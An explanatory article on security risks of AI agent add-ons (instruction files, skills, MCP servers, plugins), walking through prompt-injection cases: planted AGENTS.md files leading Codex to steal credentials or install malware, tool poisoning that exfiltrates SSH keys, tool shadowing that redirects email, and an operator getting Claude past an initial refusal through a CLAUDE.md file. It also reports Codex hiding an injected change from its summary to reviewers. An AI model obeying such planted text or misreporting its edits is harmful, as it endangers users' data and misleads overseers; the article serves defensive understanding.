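# Third-party instruction files, skills, plugins and tool servers in AI systems, and their security risks

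## From closed chat products to systems that load outside instructions

A large language model produces text. In an AI system built around one, another program can act on that text by reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Since 2023, vendors have let these systems load material written by outsiders, and four kinds are now common. An instruction file is a text file in a project folder that guides the system's work there. A skill is a folder of instructions, with optional scripts, for a particular kind of task. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers the system tools and data. A plugin is an installable package that bundles skills and MCP server settings. Here, "add-on" means any of the four.

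Add-ons adapt a general-purpose system to particular work. For example, a company can write down its release procedure once, and the system will follow it every time. Add-ons also let people whom neither the vendor nor the user has met influence which commands the system runs and what it tells the user afterwards. This influence is a security risk because the system usually works with the user's own access to files, accounts and networks.

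### Two designs

In a closed prompt-response product, two parties write the model's input. The vendor writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before everything else, and the user writes the question. The reply appears on a screen, and a person decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, which announced the company's first add-ons in 2023, explained that a model on its own can only emit text, and that another process has to follow any instructions in that text.

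An agent supplies that other process. An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it can call tools, read the results and act again. The program that runs the loop is called the client, such as Claude Code, Codex or Copilot. The client loads add-ons, enforces permissions and assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. Instruction files, skills, tool descriptions and tool results go into the same window as the vendor's rules and the user's question. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the user's message in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as only the bottom layer of a much larger prompt.

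Outside text could also reach a closed product when users pasted in emails or uploaded documents. But users chose what to share, and the product had few ways to act on the text.

### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a developer copies a project from a public code repository, installs a few skills, connects one MCP server, and then asks the agent to fix a failing test. The steps below follow OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and trade press coverage of Codex, with details from other clients where noted.

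1. The client starts with the vendor's system message and the definitions of the tools that the model may call. The vendor wrote the message and the definitions of the built-in tools. The author of the MCP server wrote the descriptions of that server's tools, and the developer approved them only in the sense of having connected the server.

2. The client adds guidance from the project folder. Codex looks for AGENTS.md, the most widely shared kind of instruction file, and by default accepts up to 32 KiB of such text, according to ZenML, which keeps a database of case studies on language-model systems. Whoever can change the project can write this file. Agents read it automatically, so unless the client asks first, the developer has in effect accepted it by opening the folder.

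3. The client lists the installed skills. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives only the name and description of each one at startup, as Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains. The skill's author wrote both, and the developer approved the skill as a whole on installing it.

4. The client appends the developer's request. This is the one part of the window that the developer wrote.

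5. The client sends everything to the model, which generates either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the client to carry out. No new text comes in from outside at this point, but all the text gathered so far bears on what the model asks for.

6. The client checks the tool call against its permission rules, in some cases asks the developer, and carries it out. Any approval here covers an action, such as running the project's tests.

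7. The client puts the result into the context window. If the model asked to read a skill's full instructions, the skill author's text enters now. If it called the MCP server, the text comes from the server's operator, or from a stranger whose web page or bug report the server fetched. The developer may have approved the call, but did so before the result existed.

8. The model reads the enlarged window, and steps 5 to 7 repeat until it gives a final answer. When the developer sends a follow-up message, the client includes the whole history of earlier turns, tool outputs among it, in the next prompt. A hostile sentence that entered once can therefore go on influencing later turns.

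In this sequence, users almost always approve a server, a folder, a package or a command, and hardly ever the text that the model then reads. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mismatch between what users approve and what skills do the "consent gap". According to the paper, a user who approves a skill gives it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. This is true of clients that treat installation as consent to everything that follows, but clients set their own permission rules, and some ask again before each risky command.

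Third-party text also takes up a larger share of the context window as users install more skills and tools. In a 2026 talk on Codex that AI Engineer summarised, the speaker contrasted the model's fairly stable core instructions with the lists of skills and tools, which grow with each installation. One remedy is to leave some tool definitions out of the initial context and supply them later. This saves space and reduces cost, but it also means that third-party text enters the context in the middle of a task.

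### Four kinds of add-on

| Add-on | What is delivered | Where it runs | When it loads | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Plain text in a project folder | The text itself does not run; the agent may run commands listed in it | When the agent works in that folder | Anyone who can change the project |
| Skill | A folder with a SKILL.md file and optional scripts | Instructions in the context window; scripts wherever the agent runs commands | Name and description at startup, the rest when a task seems to call for it | The author, once the user takes an update |
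| MCP server | A program, or a connection to one | On the user's machine or on the operator's | Tool descriptions on connection or on demand; results at each call | The operator of a remote server at any time; the publisher of a local one through a new version |
| Plugin | A package of skills, MCP server settings and sometimes client-specific parts | Wherever its parts run | On installation, then part by part | The publisher, through the client's update process |

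Text and code are less separate than they look in the table. An AGENTS.md file has no required fields and contains no program, but if it lists test commands, the agent will try to run the relevant ones and fix any failures before it finishes, according to the AGENTS.md project's page. A skill can also include a script. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms with a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Claude can run the script without loading it into the context window, and therefore without reading the code.

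Skills and MCP servers also differ in what defenders can log, a difference central to an analysis by Noma Security, a security vendor, reported in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. When an agent calls an MCP tool, defenders can log the parameters sent and the response returned. When an agent loads a skill, they can log the loading, but they can only guess whether a particular sentence in the skill led to a later deleted file or sent email. Skills have the advantage when it comes to later changes, because a skill is usually a static copy that stays the same until somebody updates it, whereas a client set to fetch the newest version of an MCP server may load different code each time it starts.

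### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. In an example from The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve the CV, and the system follows the sentence instead of assessing it as part of the document.

The weakness comes from how a model takes in text. Software splits the whole context window into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts the next token from the sequence so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said, in remarks carried by ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Clients do label the parts of the context. Codex, for example, sends each message with a role,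 and OpenAI's server arranges the prompt in a fixed order, with the system message first and the conversation last. Developers can train a model to tend to give some roles more weight than others. But the labels are part of the same token sequence, and no separate mechanism in the model stops a sentence in a tool result from acting as a command.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as part of its own query. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. The NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In its view,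 filters that detect injected text and training that teaches models to tell instructions from data both try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. Models can still get much better at ignoring hostile text, even without a guarantee that they always will.

Add-ons make this problem worse. A model that recognised the CV as data would be safe from its hidden sentence. But skills and instruction files are meant to be followed, so even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would correctly classify a malicious skill as instructions and might then follow it. The risk depends on whether the add-on's author deserves the authority the client has given them, which is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

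### Ambient authority

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's ambient authority, meaning the files, credentials and network access it already holds. Any add-on the agent follows can use that access. A developer who starts a coding agent from an ordinary account may give it the account's source code, saved passwords and open internet connection. The add-on's author doesn't need direct access to any of these, because the agent has it and acts on the author's text.

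Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into making a request on their behalf. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating prompt injection as an attack on an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but for a language model the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. It adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk may be a poor use of the technology.

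Liu and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL, a network security company's threat research group, got a skill advertised as a tool for making animated images to silently download and run ransomware. The skill already had permission to download and execute code, so it did not have to break into anything. Liu and colleagues also compare add-ons with older kinds of extension. They rate browser extensions as moderately vetted and sandboxed, meaning the browser limits what the extension's code can reach. They rate both skills and MCP servers as having full code execution and minimal vetting. These are coarse ratings of whole ecosystems. A client can run an agent's commands in its own sandbox, and a remote MCP server's code runs on its operator's machine, so it can access only what the agent sends it from the user's files.

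In companies, an agent can be given more access than any one person has. Noma describes a common failure in which an agent runs under a shared service account with broad permissions, so every successful attack gains all of that account's access.

### How the formats developed

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, the date of its post quoted in ForkLog's *ChatGPT gains plugin support*. Despite the name, they resembled today's MCP servers more than today's plugins. A developer built a web service and described it in a manifest file, and OpenAI placed documentation for the enabled plugins in the model's context. The manifest had one description for humans and another for the model, so even in this first format the user and the model could be reading different descriptions of the same plugin. OpenAI's testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt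 injection and send fraudulent emails. By early June 2023, the developer Simon Willison had recorded the first working demonstration he had seen of data theft through plugins. In it, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used one plugin to fetch a web page, and text on that page triggered another plugin. OpenAI has since retired the plugins.

Anthropic released MCP as an open standard on 25 November 2024 to replace custom connectors for every data source with a single protocol (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). At launch, the Claude desktop app started servers as processes on the user's own computer, as Willison noted the same day (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Operators later put many servers online as remote services.

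Two text formats followed in 2025. OpenAI released AGENTS.md in August, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page dates the first entry in the format's code repository to 19 August. Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Liu and colleagues date the open standard to October too, but Anthropic's page gives the December date.

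Control of the formats then began to move away from single companies. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open source agent framework. Anthropic donated Agent Skills on 22 October 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took in Open Responses from OpenAI, OpenEnv from Hugging Face and OpenSandbox from Alibaba.

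Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format for skills and MCP servers, appeared on 6 August 2026. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) lists AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel as co-publishers. Kirschner (2026), one of the standard's maintainers, explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, a guest post for the foundation, that the standard has its own steering committee and is not a foundation project. Version 1.0 specifies where the files go but does not cover permissions, sandboxing, publisher identity or signatures, so the same package can move between clients with quite different safeguards.

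The public supply is already large. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces, which are catalogues where users find and install skills. On 9 March 2026 the marketplaces listed 18,412, 86,800 and 36,109 entries. These listings overlap heavily because many point to the same GitHub repositories, so the researchers removed exact duplicates. Their total is probably an undercount of what was public at the time, because they left out one collection of 13,304 skills and could not open 188 repositories. The skills they found through GitHub belonged to 14,197 account owners. For the other formats, there are only round numbers from the Agentic AI Foundation's launch in December 2025: more than 10,000 published MCP servers, and more than 60,000 open source projects and agent frameworks using AGENTS.md.

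## Instruction files and skills: how text becomes behaviour

Skills and instruction files are mostly Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and have no effect until a client loads them. The user has at least chosen to install a skill, whereas a project instruction file can come with a folder the user opened for another reason.

### Inside a skill folder

Anthropic explains that SKILL.md opens with a short block of labelled fields, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The official Agent Skills specification also provides for scripts, a folder of reference documents, and a folder of assets such as templates, images and lookup tables. The limits below come from stuffbucket's *Agent Skills Specification*, a third-party summary.

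| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | Identifier of up to 64 characters, identical to the folder's name |
| description | Yes | What the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters |
| license | No | Name of a licence or a reference to one |
| compatibility | No | What the skill needs from its environment, in up to 500 characters |
| metadata | No | Further labelled values, such as the author's name |
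| allowed-tools | No | Tools that the author wants the client to approve in advance |

The skill's author types all of these, so a name in the metadata field is not evidence of who wrote the skill, nor is the description evidence of what the instructions contain.

Willison (2025) read the whole specification in a few minutes and judged it heavily under-specified. One of his examples is the metadata field, where clients may store any extra properties they like. Two clients can both support the format and treat the same folder differently.

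### Loading in three stages

The client holds back most of a skill until a task calls for it, which the specification calls progressive disclosure. If a developer has installed fifty skills, one of which drafts release notes, and asks the agent to write the notes for a new version, the client loads more of that skill and still holds back most of the other forty-nine.

1. At startup the client loads the name and description of every skill. The specification puts these at about 100 tokens per skill, so the fifty take up 50 × 100 = 5,000 tokens before the developer has typed anything.

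2. The model compares the request with the descriptions and picks the release-notes skill. The agent then reads the full SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens; say that these run to 1,500.

3. The instructions mention a script that lists recent changes and a style guide among the reference documents. The agent runs the script, which prints 400 tokens of results, and reads the style guide, which adds 600. The script's own code stays out of the context window unless the agent opens the file.

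The skills have now taken up 5,000 + 1,500 + 400 + 600 = 7,500 tokens. If the client had loaded the instructions of all fifty skills, each at the recommended maximum length, those instructions alone would have taken up 250,000 tokens.

In the example, the model reads all 50 descriptions in every session, although 49 of them have nothing to do with release notes. Descriptions can also be much longer than 100 tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a description of the maximum length is about 250 tokens, so 50 of them would total about 12,500.

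In the second stage, the model decides whether to load a skill based on text that the skill's author wrote. An agent will probably load a skill described as suitable for every kind of document more often than one described narrowly. The third stage is harder to review, because someone who has read all of SKILL.md may still not have read the script or the reference documents, which can also contain instructions.

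### Pre-approved tools

A skill's allowed-tools field lists the tools that the agent may use without further approval. It is not a complete list of what the skill may do, although its name suggests that. The example Willison quotes from the specification covers git commands, reading files, and commands for jq, a program that processes structured data.

Suppose the release-notes skill carries that list. The agent can run git to collect the changes without prompting the developer. If the instructions also include uploading the finished notes to a website, the list does not cover the upload, so the client's ordinary permission rules apply. The client may prompt the developer, refuse the command or, if the developer has already allowed such commands, run it. The list does not restrict what the skill's author can put in the instructions, so a short list, or none at all, does not show that a skill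 is limited.

A short entry can also permit a lot, since a rule that allows every Python command allows any program written in Python. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a classifier checks tool calls in place of the user, suspends rules this broad because they would let arbitrary code past the classifier, according to @IT's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese trade press article. The specification marks the field as experimental and warns that support may differ between clients, so a company that reviews a skill in one client cannot assume that another will ask the user for approval at the same points.

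### The consent gap in practice

Staged loading widens what Liu and colleagues call the "consent gap". At installation, the user typically sees a name and a description, and may never open the instructions and scripts that later guide the agent.

In a demonstration from Cato CTRL, *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, Cherny (2025) modified an open-source skill that Anthropic had built for making GIF animations. She added a helper function that looked like a finishing step for the completed image but downloaded and ran an external script containing MedusaLocker, a known family of ransomware.

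Two checks took place before the ransomware ran. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) explains that Claude reviewed the skill's code but could not see the code that the function would fetch later. Claude also asked the user for approval. According to HEAL Security, that request covered the main script and did not show what the helper function would do. Once the user agreed, the function ran without another prompt and the ransomware could encrypt the user's files.

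The ransomware was not in the folder, so a reviewer could not have found it there. The folder did contain a function that downloads and runs unknown code, which a reviewer could have found and which a GIF tool has no obvious need for. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence against approving a script by its apparent purpose than against reviewing skills at all. It was also a researcher's experiment, and a real victim would first have had to install the altered copy instead of Anthropic's original. That mistake is plausible because an altered copy can benefit from the original's reputation, and Cherny counted more than 17,000 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) for Claude Skills within two months of launch.

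### Files that load with a folder

The client finds a project instruction file by looking for specific filenames in specific locations, without anyone installing it. The locations differ between clients.

Codex starts with a personal file in the user's Codex directory, which applies to every project. It then works down from the top of the repository to the folder where the user started it. In each folder it looks for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any other names the user has configured, and takes at most one file. Outside a repository it checks only the current folder. Codex joins the files in order until it reaches the size limit. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, guidance from folders closer to the current one overrides guidance from further up because it appears later in the combined prompt.

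Claude Code has its own instruction file format, CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads the project's own file and those in the folders above the working folder in full at launch, but loads a file in a subfolder only when Claude reads something there. So if a project includes a copy of a third-party library with its own CLAUDE.md, the library author's instructions enter the context window the first time Claude reads the library's code.

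On 18 September 2026, an Anthropic employee announced in a post that Claude Code would read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md (quoted in Sarajčić, 2026, *I don't want AGENTS.md*). According to Anthropic, the feature needs version 2.1.277 or later, and users can set Claude Code to read both files or only CLAUDE.md. An AGENTS.md written for Codex can now affect Claude Code's behaviour too.

Other files in the same folder configure the client directly, and some of them can start programs.

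| File | Client | What it contains | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | Guidance in prose | At launch, or when Claude reads files in that subfolder |
| AGENTS.md | Codex | Guidance in prose | At the start of a session in a trusted folder |
| AGENTS.md | Claude Code | Guidance in prose | By default, when there is no CLAUDE.md |
| .claude/settings.json, .mcp.json | Claude Code | Client settings; MCP servers to start | After a folder-trust warning |
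| .codex/hooks.json, .codex/config.toml | Codex | Hooks, which are commands that the client runs at set moments; other settings | Hooks load once the user trusts the project's .codex settings |
| README.md | Any | A description of the project for people | If the agent reads it during a task, with no trust warning |

Anthropic tells users that Claude treats CLAUDE.md "as context, not enforced configuration", and that they should use a hook if they want to block an action whatever Claude decides. A line in CLAUDE.md that forbids changes to a live database therefore makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. An attacker's line in the same file is equally uncertain to work, but the attacker may need it to work only once.

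Some developers doubt that a whole repository should share one instruction file, even when everyone involved is honest. Sarajčić objects that planning, coding and reviewing agents have different jobs, and that a reviewer that reads the builder's instructions adopts the builder's framing. He would put rules that must hold for everyone into mechanisms that can enforce them. Anthropic's milder advice is that Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are more specific and concise. Both arguments rest on design and experience, not on measurements of how many more tasks an agent completes with such a file.

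There is evidence, though, that an instruction file can strongly influence an agent's behaviour. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish trade press article, recounts a case from a 2026 report by the security company Check Point. A single operator broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Claude refused at first. The operator then put guidance on penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies commission to find their own weaknesses, into a CLAUDE.md file, which every later session loaded automatically. Over 34 sessions the operator wrote 1,088 commands and the AI carried out 5,317. The user and the attacker were the same person, so this was misuse and not an attack on a user. The case still shows that guidance written once in a file can affect every later session without the operator having to repeat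 it.

Attackers can use the same mechanism against users. Backslash Security added an AGENTS.md file to a repository, written to look like ordinary project configuration, then copied the repository and gave Codex a routine repair task. Codex read stored cloud credentials and npm publishing tokens and gathered them in one place. Because npm is a public library of JavaScript packages, an attacker with those tokens could publish malicious packages under the developer's name.

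Reviewing a repository before opening it does not always help either, because the instruction file may not exist yet. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security testers wrote a malicious software library and made an ordinary project depend on it. During setup, the library's code detected that it was running under Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex followed it, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer.

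OpenAI acknowledged NVIDIA's report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised library. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, since whoever controls the library can already run code on the machine, and NVIDIA agrees that the attacker starts with some code execution. But the attacker also gains an agent that edits the developer's own source code and then describes the edits misleadingly, which would be hard to do with the library alone.

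### What a trust prompt covers

Clients try to limit these risks by asking users whether they trust a folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), configuration files such as .mcp.json trigger Claude Code's warning. Codex loads a project's hooks only after the user has trusted the project's settings (OpenAI, *Advanced Configuration*). It also follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

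The trust prompt does not show users everything they authorise by accepting it. With an attack called TrustFall, the security company Adversa AI showed that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI all start the MCP servers defined in a project as soon as the developer accepts the prompt. Adversa AI's *SymJack*, an account of a follow-up attack, reports that the dialog does not display that configuration. A developer who clicks "trust" to read source code may therefore start a program written by a stranger.

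Approval of a folder also carried over to every future session in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, according to February 2026 research described in Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. The folder's contents can change in the meantime, for example when the developer downloads a colleague's latest edits. All three vendors closed the report without a fix. Anthropic classed it as informative, OpenAI gave it its lowest-priority informational label, and Google marked it "Won't Fix". Antunovic accepts that the vendors designed the feature this way but still considers it a vulnerability.

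Much of this dispute is about what clicking "trust" means. Vendors treat the click as making the user responsible for a folder's contents. The security company Forever Security reported that a local web page in a rigged project could read files elsewhere on the developer's disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports and cited the trust prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Forever's Gal Weizman answered that coding tools are unusable in a folder the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic was not entirely consistent, declining the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepting as valid one that Noma Security filed a day later.

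Anthropic's data on a related dialog give Weizman some support. @IT reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that in a controlled test only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command. Those requests concern single commands, so the figures apply only loosely to dialogs about whole folders.

Text can also bypass the prompt altogether. In July 2026 The Hacker News covered an attack that hides in a README, a file that nearly every repository has and that raises no trust warning. The README recommends running a security-checking script that comes with the project. When a developer asks for a security test, the agent reads the README, treats the script as part of the task and runs it. According to AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the original report, the attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with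 GPT-5.5. It required Claude Code's automatic mode or Codex's automatic review, but no skill, plugin, MCP server or configuration file. Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, which made the condition for Claude Code much more common.

### When project files acted before consent

Vendors accept a report as a flaw when their client acts before the user has agreed to anything. Check Point found several such flaws in Claude Code. A setting hidden in a project's .claude/settings.json ran the attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, without the developer opening the file or approving the command. A project's .mcp.json could start a malicious MCP server without any on-screen warning. A separate flaw let an attacker route the developer's session through a server the attacker controlled and capture login tokens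 and keys.

All of these have since been fixed. By July 2026 Anthropic had shipped three patches in six months against attacks through configuration files, according to The Hacker News. Such patches ensure that the user is asked before the command runs. They don't make the user's answer better informed, and they don't address prose that the model reads as guidance. Check Point also complains that many coding agents automatically trust project settings and MCP servers, even when these arrived with a stranger's proposed change.

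Settings files can also leak a developer's secrets to the public. Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found 428 in which the developer had accidentally included a local Claude Code settings file. About 33 of those files contained working credentials for npm, GitHub or Hugging Face.

### The planted file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security published a case that combines automatic loading with lasting trust (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package that researchers already knew to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file disguised as ordinary engineering notes in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. None of the package's code ran, and Forever could not establish how the file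 had arrived.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* explains that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the page's author chooses the file's name and contents. This stopped being dangerous for programs once operating systems began to ask before running anything from the internet, but no such check applies to text files. The user may have told Codex to trust Downloads months earlier, when the folder held only their own documents.

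The researchers then tested the whole chain in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the attacker's original file, changed its own settings and installed the real package. The researchers used the real package once and, for most other runs, a harmless substitute that opens a calculator. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. The altered settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions run the attacker's command in any project.

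Claude Code was more resistant, so the researchers had to write a different file. This CLAUDE.md presented a small settings change as the setup for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. With a captured token, the researchers could act as the user without running code on the victim's machine. In about a fifth of tests, they also got code to run within the same session. Because the Codex and Claude Code results come from different files with different goals, they do not measure how much safer one client is than the other.

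Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, cautions that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer did confirm one step of the attack, that a demonstration page can drop a harmless file into the Downloads folder. Forever found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and it recorded more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. But its customers are companies, and a company may count because of a single employee. Forever also found one planted file in use, which is good evidence that somebody has tried the attack but does not show how widespread it is.

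Forever's researchers see no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is doing what its makers built it to do. That seems too generous to the clients. Forever itself traces the problem to a folder that websites can write to and that the client trusts as though the user had filled it. A client could refuse to treat Downloads as a trusted project, or ask again when an instruction file has appeared or changed since the user gave consent. Either change would mean an occasional extra prompt for users, which many would presumably click through.

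Until clients change, users have to protect themselves. The researchers advise them never to start an agent in Downloads and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. They also recommend reading any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the user did not write, including one in a newly copied repository, before an agent loads it. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace the login token at once, because a thief can use a stolen token as a live session.

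## MCP servers: how tool descriptions and results steer an agent

A skill or instruction file gives the agent text written in advance. An MCP server can also produce new text while the agent works, so instructions can reach the model through tool results as well as tool descriptions.

### From connection to result

The protocol's current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, still described it as current in September. When the maintainers announced the revision, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

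*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a user who has connected a weather server and asks for the weather in New York.

1. The client connects. To start a local server, it runs a command from a configuration file and then exchanges messages with that program through the program's standard input and output, a method called stdio. It reaches a remote server over the web. Anyone who can edit the configuration file can choose which program the client starts.

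2. The client and the server exchange protocol versions and capabilities, meaning the optional features that each supports. They used to do this in an opening handshake. According to the new revision's changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the client now attaches the information to every request, and it may also ask the server to describe itself. A server can give any name it likes, so the specification warns clients not to rely on the name to tell servers apart.

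3. The client asks for a list of tools. For each one the server returns a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts. The weather tool accepts a location, and the schema has a short description of that input too. The server can add annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted, but the specification has no such rule for descriptions.

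4. The client puts the tool definitions into the context window, and the model picks a tool by comparing them with the user's request. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, in which case the model could pick the wrong one. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to show which server each tool belongs to.

5. The client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs that the model has written, here "New York". This is where data can leave the user's machine, because the model can write anything from its context window into an input.

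6. The server returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The server can also return an error message, which the model reads so that it can correct the call, or a request for more information from the user, such as a username. A hostile operator can put instructions in the result or the error, or ask the user for information that the tool does not need.

The specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients should show users the inputs before sending them. It uses "should" for recommendations, so a client can conform without doing either.

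Some firmer rules work only if server operators follow them. Since July 2026, a server must show the same tool list on every connection, except for differences based on the caller's permissions. A hostile operator could still show a harmless list to a security scanner and a different one to users, and a client that sees only its own list could not detect the difference.

### Local and remote servers

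A local server runs on the user's machine, usually with the user's permissions, so its author can steal or delete files with ordinary code, without manipulating the model. But the user or a security team can read the code, run it in a sandbox and keep using a version they have checked.

The user of a remote server sees only its tool descriptions and results, and the operator can record every input. Schneider notes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator can even change the descriptions on a timer. A local server has the advantage of changing only through an update, but he adds that this advantage is often theoretical because few users or tools inspect what an update has changed.

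A remote server normally receives only what the agent sends it, but a flaw in the client can give it more access. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes a 2025 case in which a malicious server returned a specially written sign-in address. The widely used connector mcp-remote passed the address to the operating system's command shell, which could run part of it as a command.

### What the user saw and what the model read

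Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025 and demonstrated it with a tool that adds two numbers.

The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent. The tool accepted the two numbers and a text input with an innocuous label. Its description contained an ordinary sentence about addition, then instructions for the model to read two of the user's files, copy their contents into the text input and not mention this to the user. One file held Cursor's MCP settings, which typically include credentials for other servers. The other held the user's private SSH key, which is used to log in to other computers.

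| Stage | What the user saw | What the model read or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | A tool that adds two numbers | The full description, with the hidden instructions |
| Request | Their own request for a sum | The request, together with the description |
| Approval | The tool's name and a shortened view of its inputs | The two numbers and the contents of both files |
| Answer | An explanation of the arithmetic | Instructions to use that explanation to cover the file reading |

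The tool's code only added the numbers. The tool needed no code for stealing data, because the server receives whatever the model writes into the inputs. A reviewer who checked only what the code did would have found nothing wrong.

The user also approved the call. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog left out the private key even when expanded. If the client had shown the full inputs, an attentive user might have wondered why adding numbers required a private key. But Invariant warns that an attacker can tell the model to encode the data first, which would make it much harder to recognise.

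Invariant ran the test on a single client with the models of early 2025 and reported no success rate. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it worked, which researchers later studied with a benchmark called MCPTox. Invariant, which sells security tools for agents, called the problem a critical vulnerability in the protocol. That label is debatable, because much of the damage depended on how Cursor displayed the call and how the model treated the tool description.

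### A tool that the agent never calls

Invariant's second experiment is more worrying because the agent did not need to use the attacker's tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. This time, in the addition tool's description, the attacker claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The address belonged to the attacker.

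When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant calls this "tool shadowing". The attack works because the client puts the descriptions from all connected servers into one context window, even though each server has a separate connection.

Shadowing is hard to investigate afterwards. The conversation log shows a call to the trusted email tool, and the wrong address appears only in that call's inputs. The malicious server receives no tool call. An investigator would have to compare the address with the user's request and then search the descriptions of every tool available at the time. Adding server names to tool names, as the specification recommends, would prevent confusion between two email tools but would not stop one tool's description from influencing the use of another.

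A company can meet the same problem with a server it has already approved. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) describes an example from guidance Microsoft published on 30 June 2026. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making custom agents, to help with supplier invoices. The agent can consult the company's list of approved suppliers, use Outlook, and check bank details through a third-party MCP server. The team's service owner approves that server without a separate security review.

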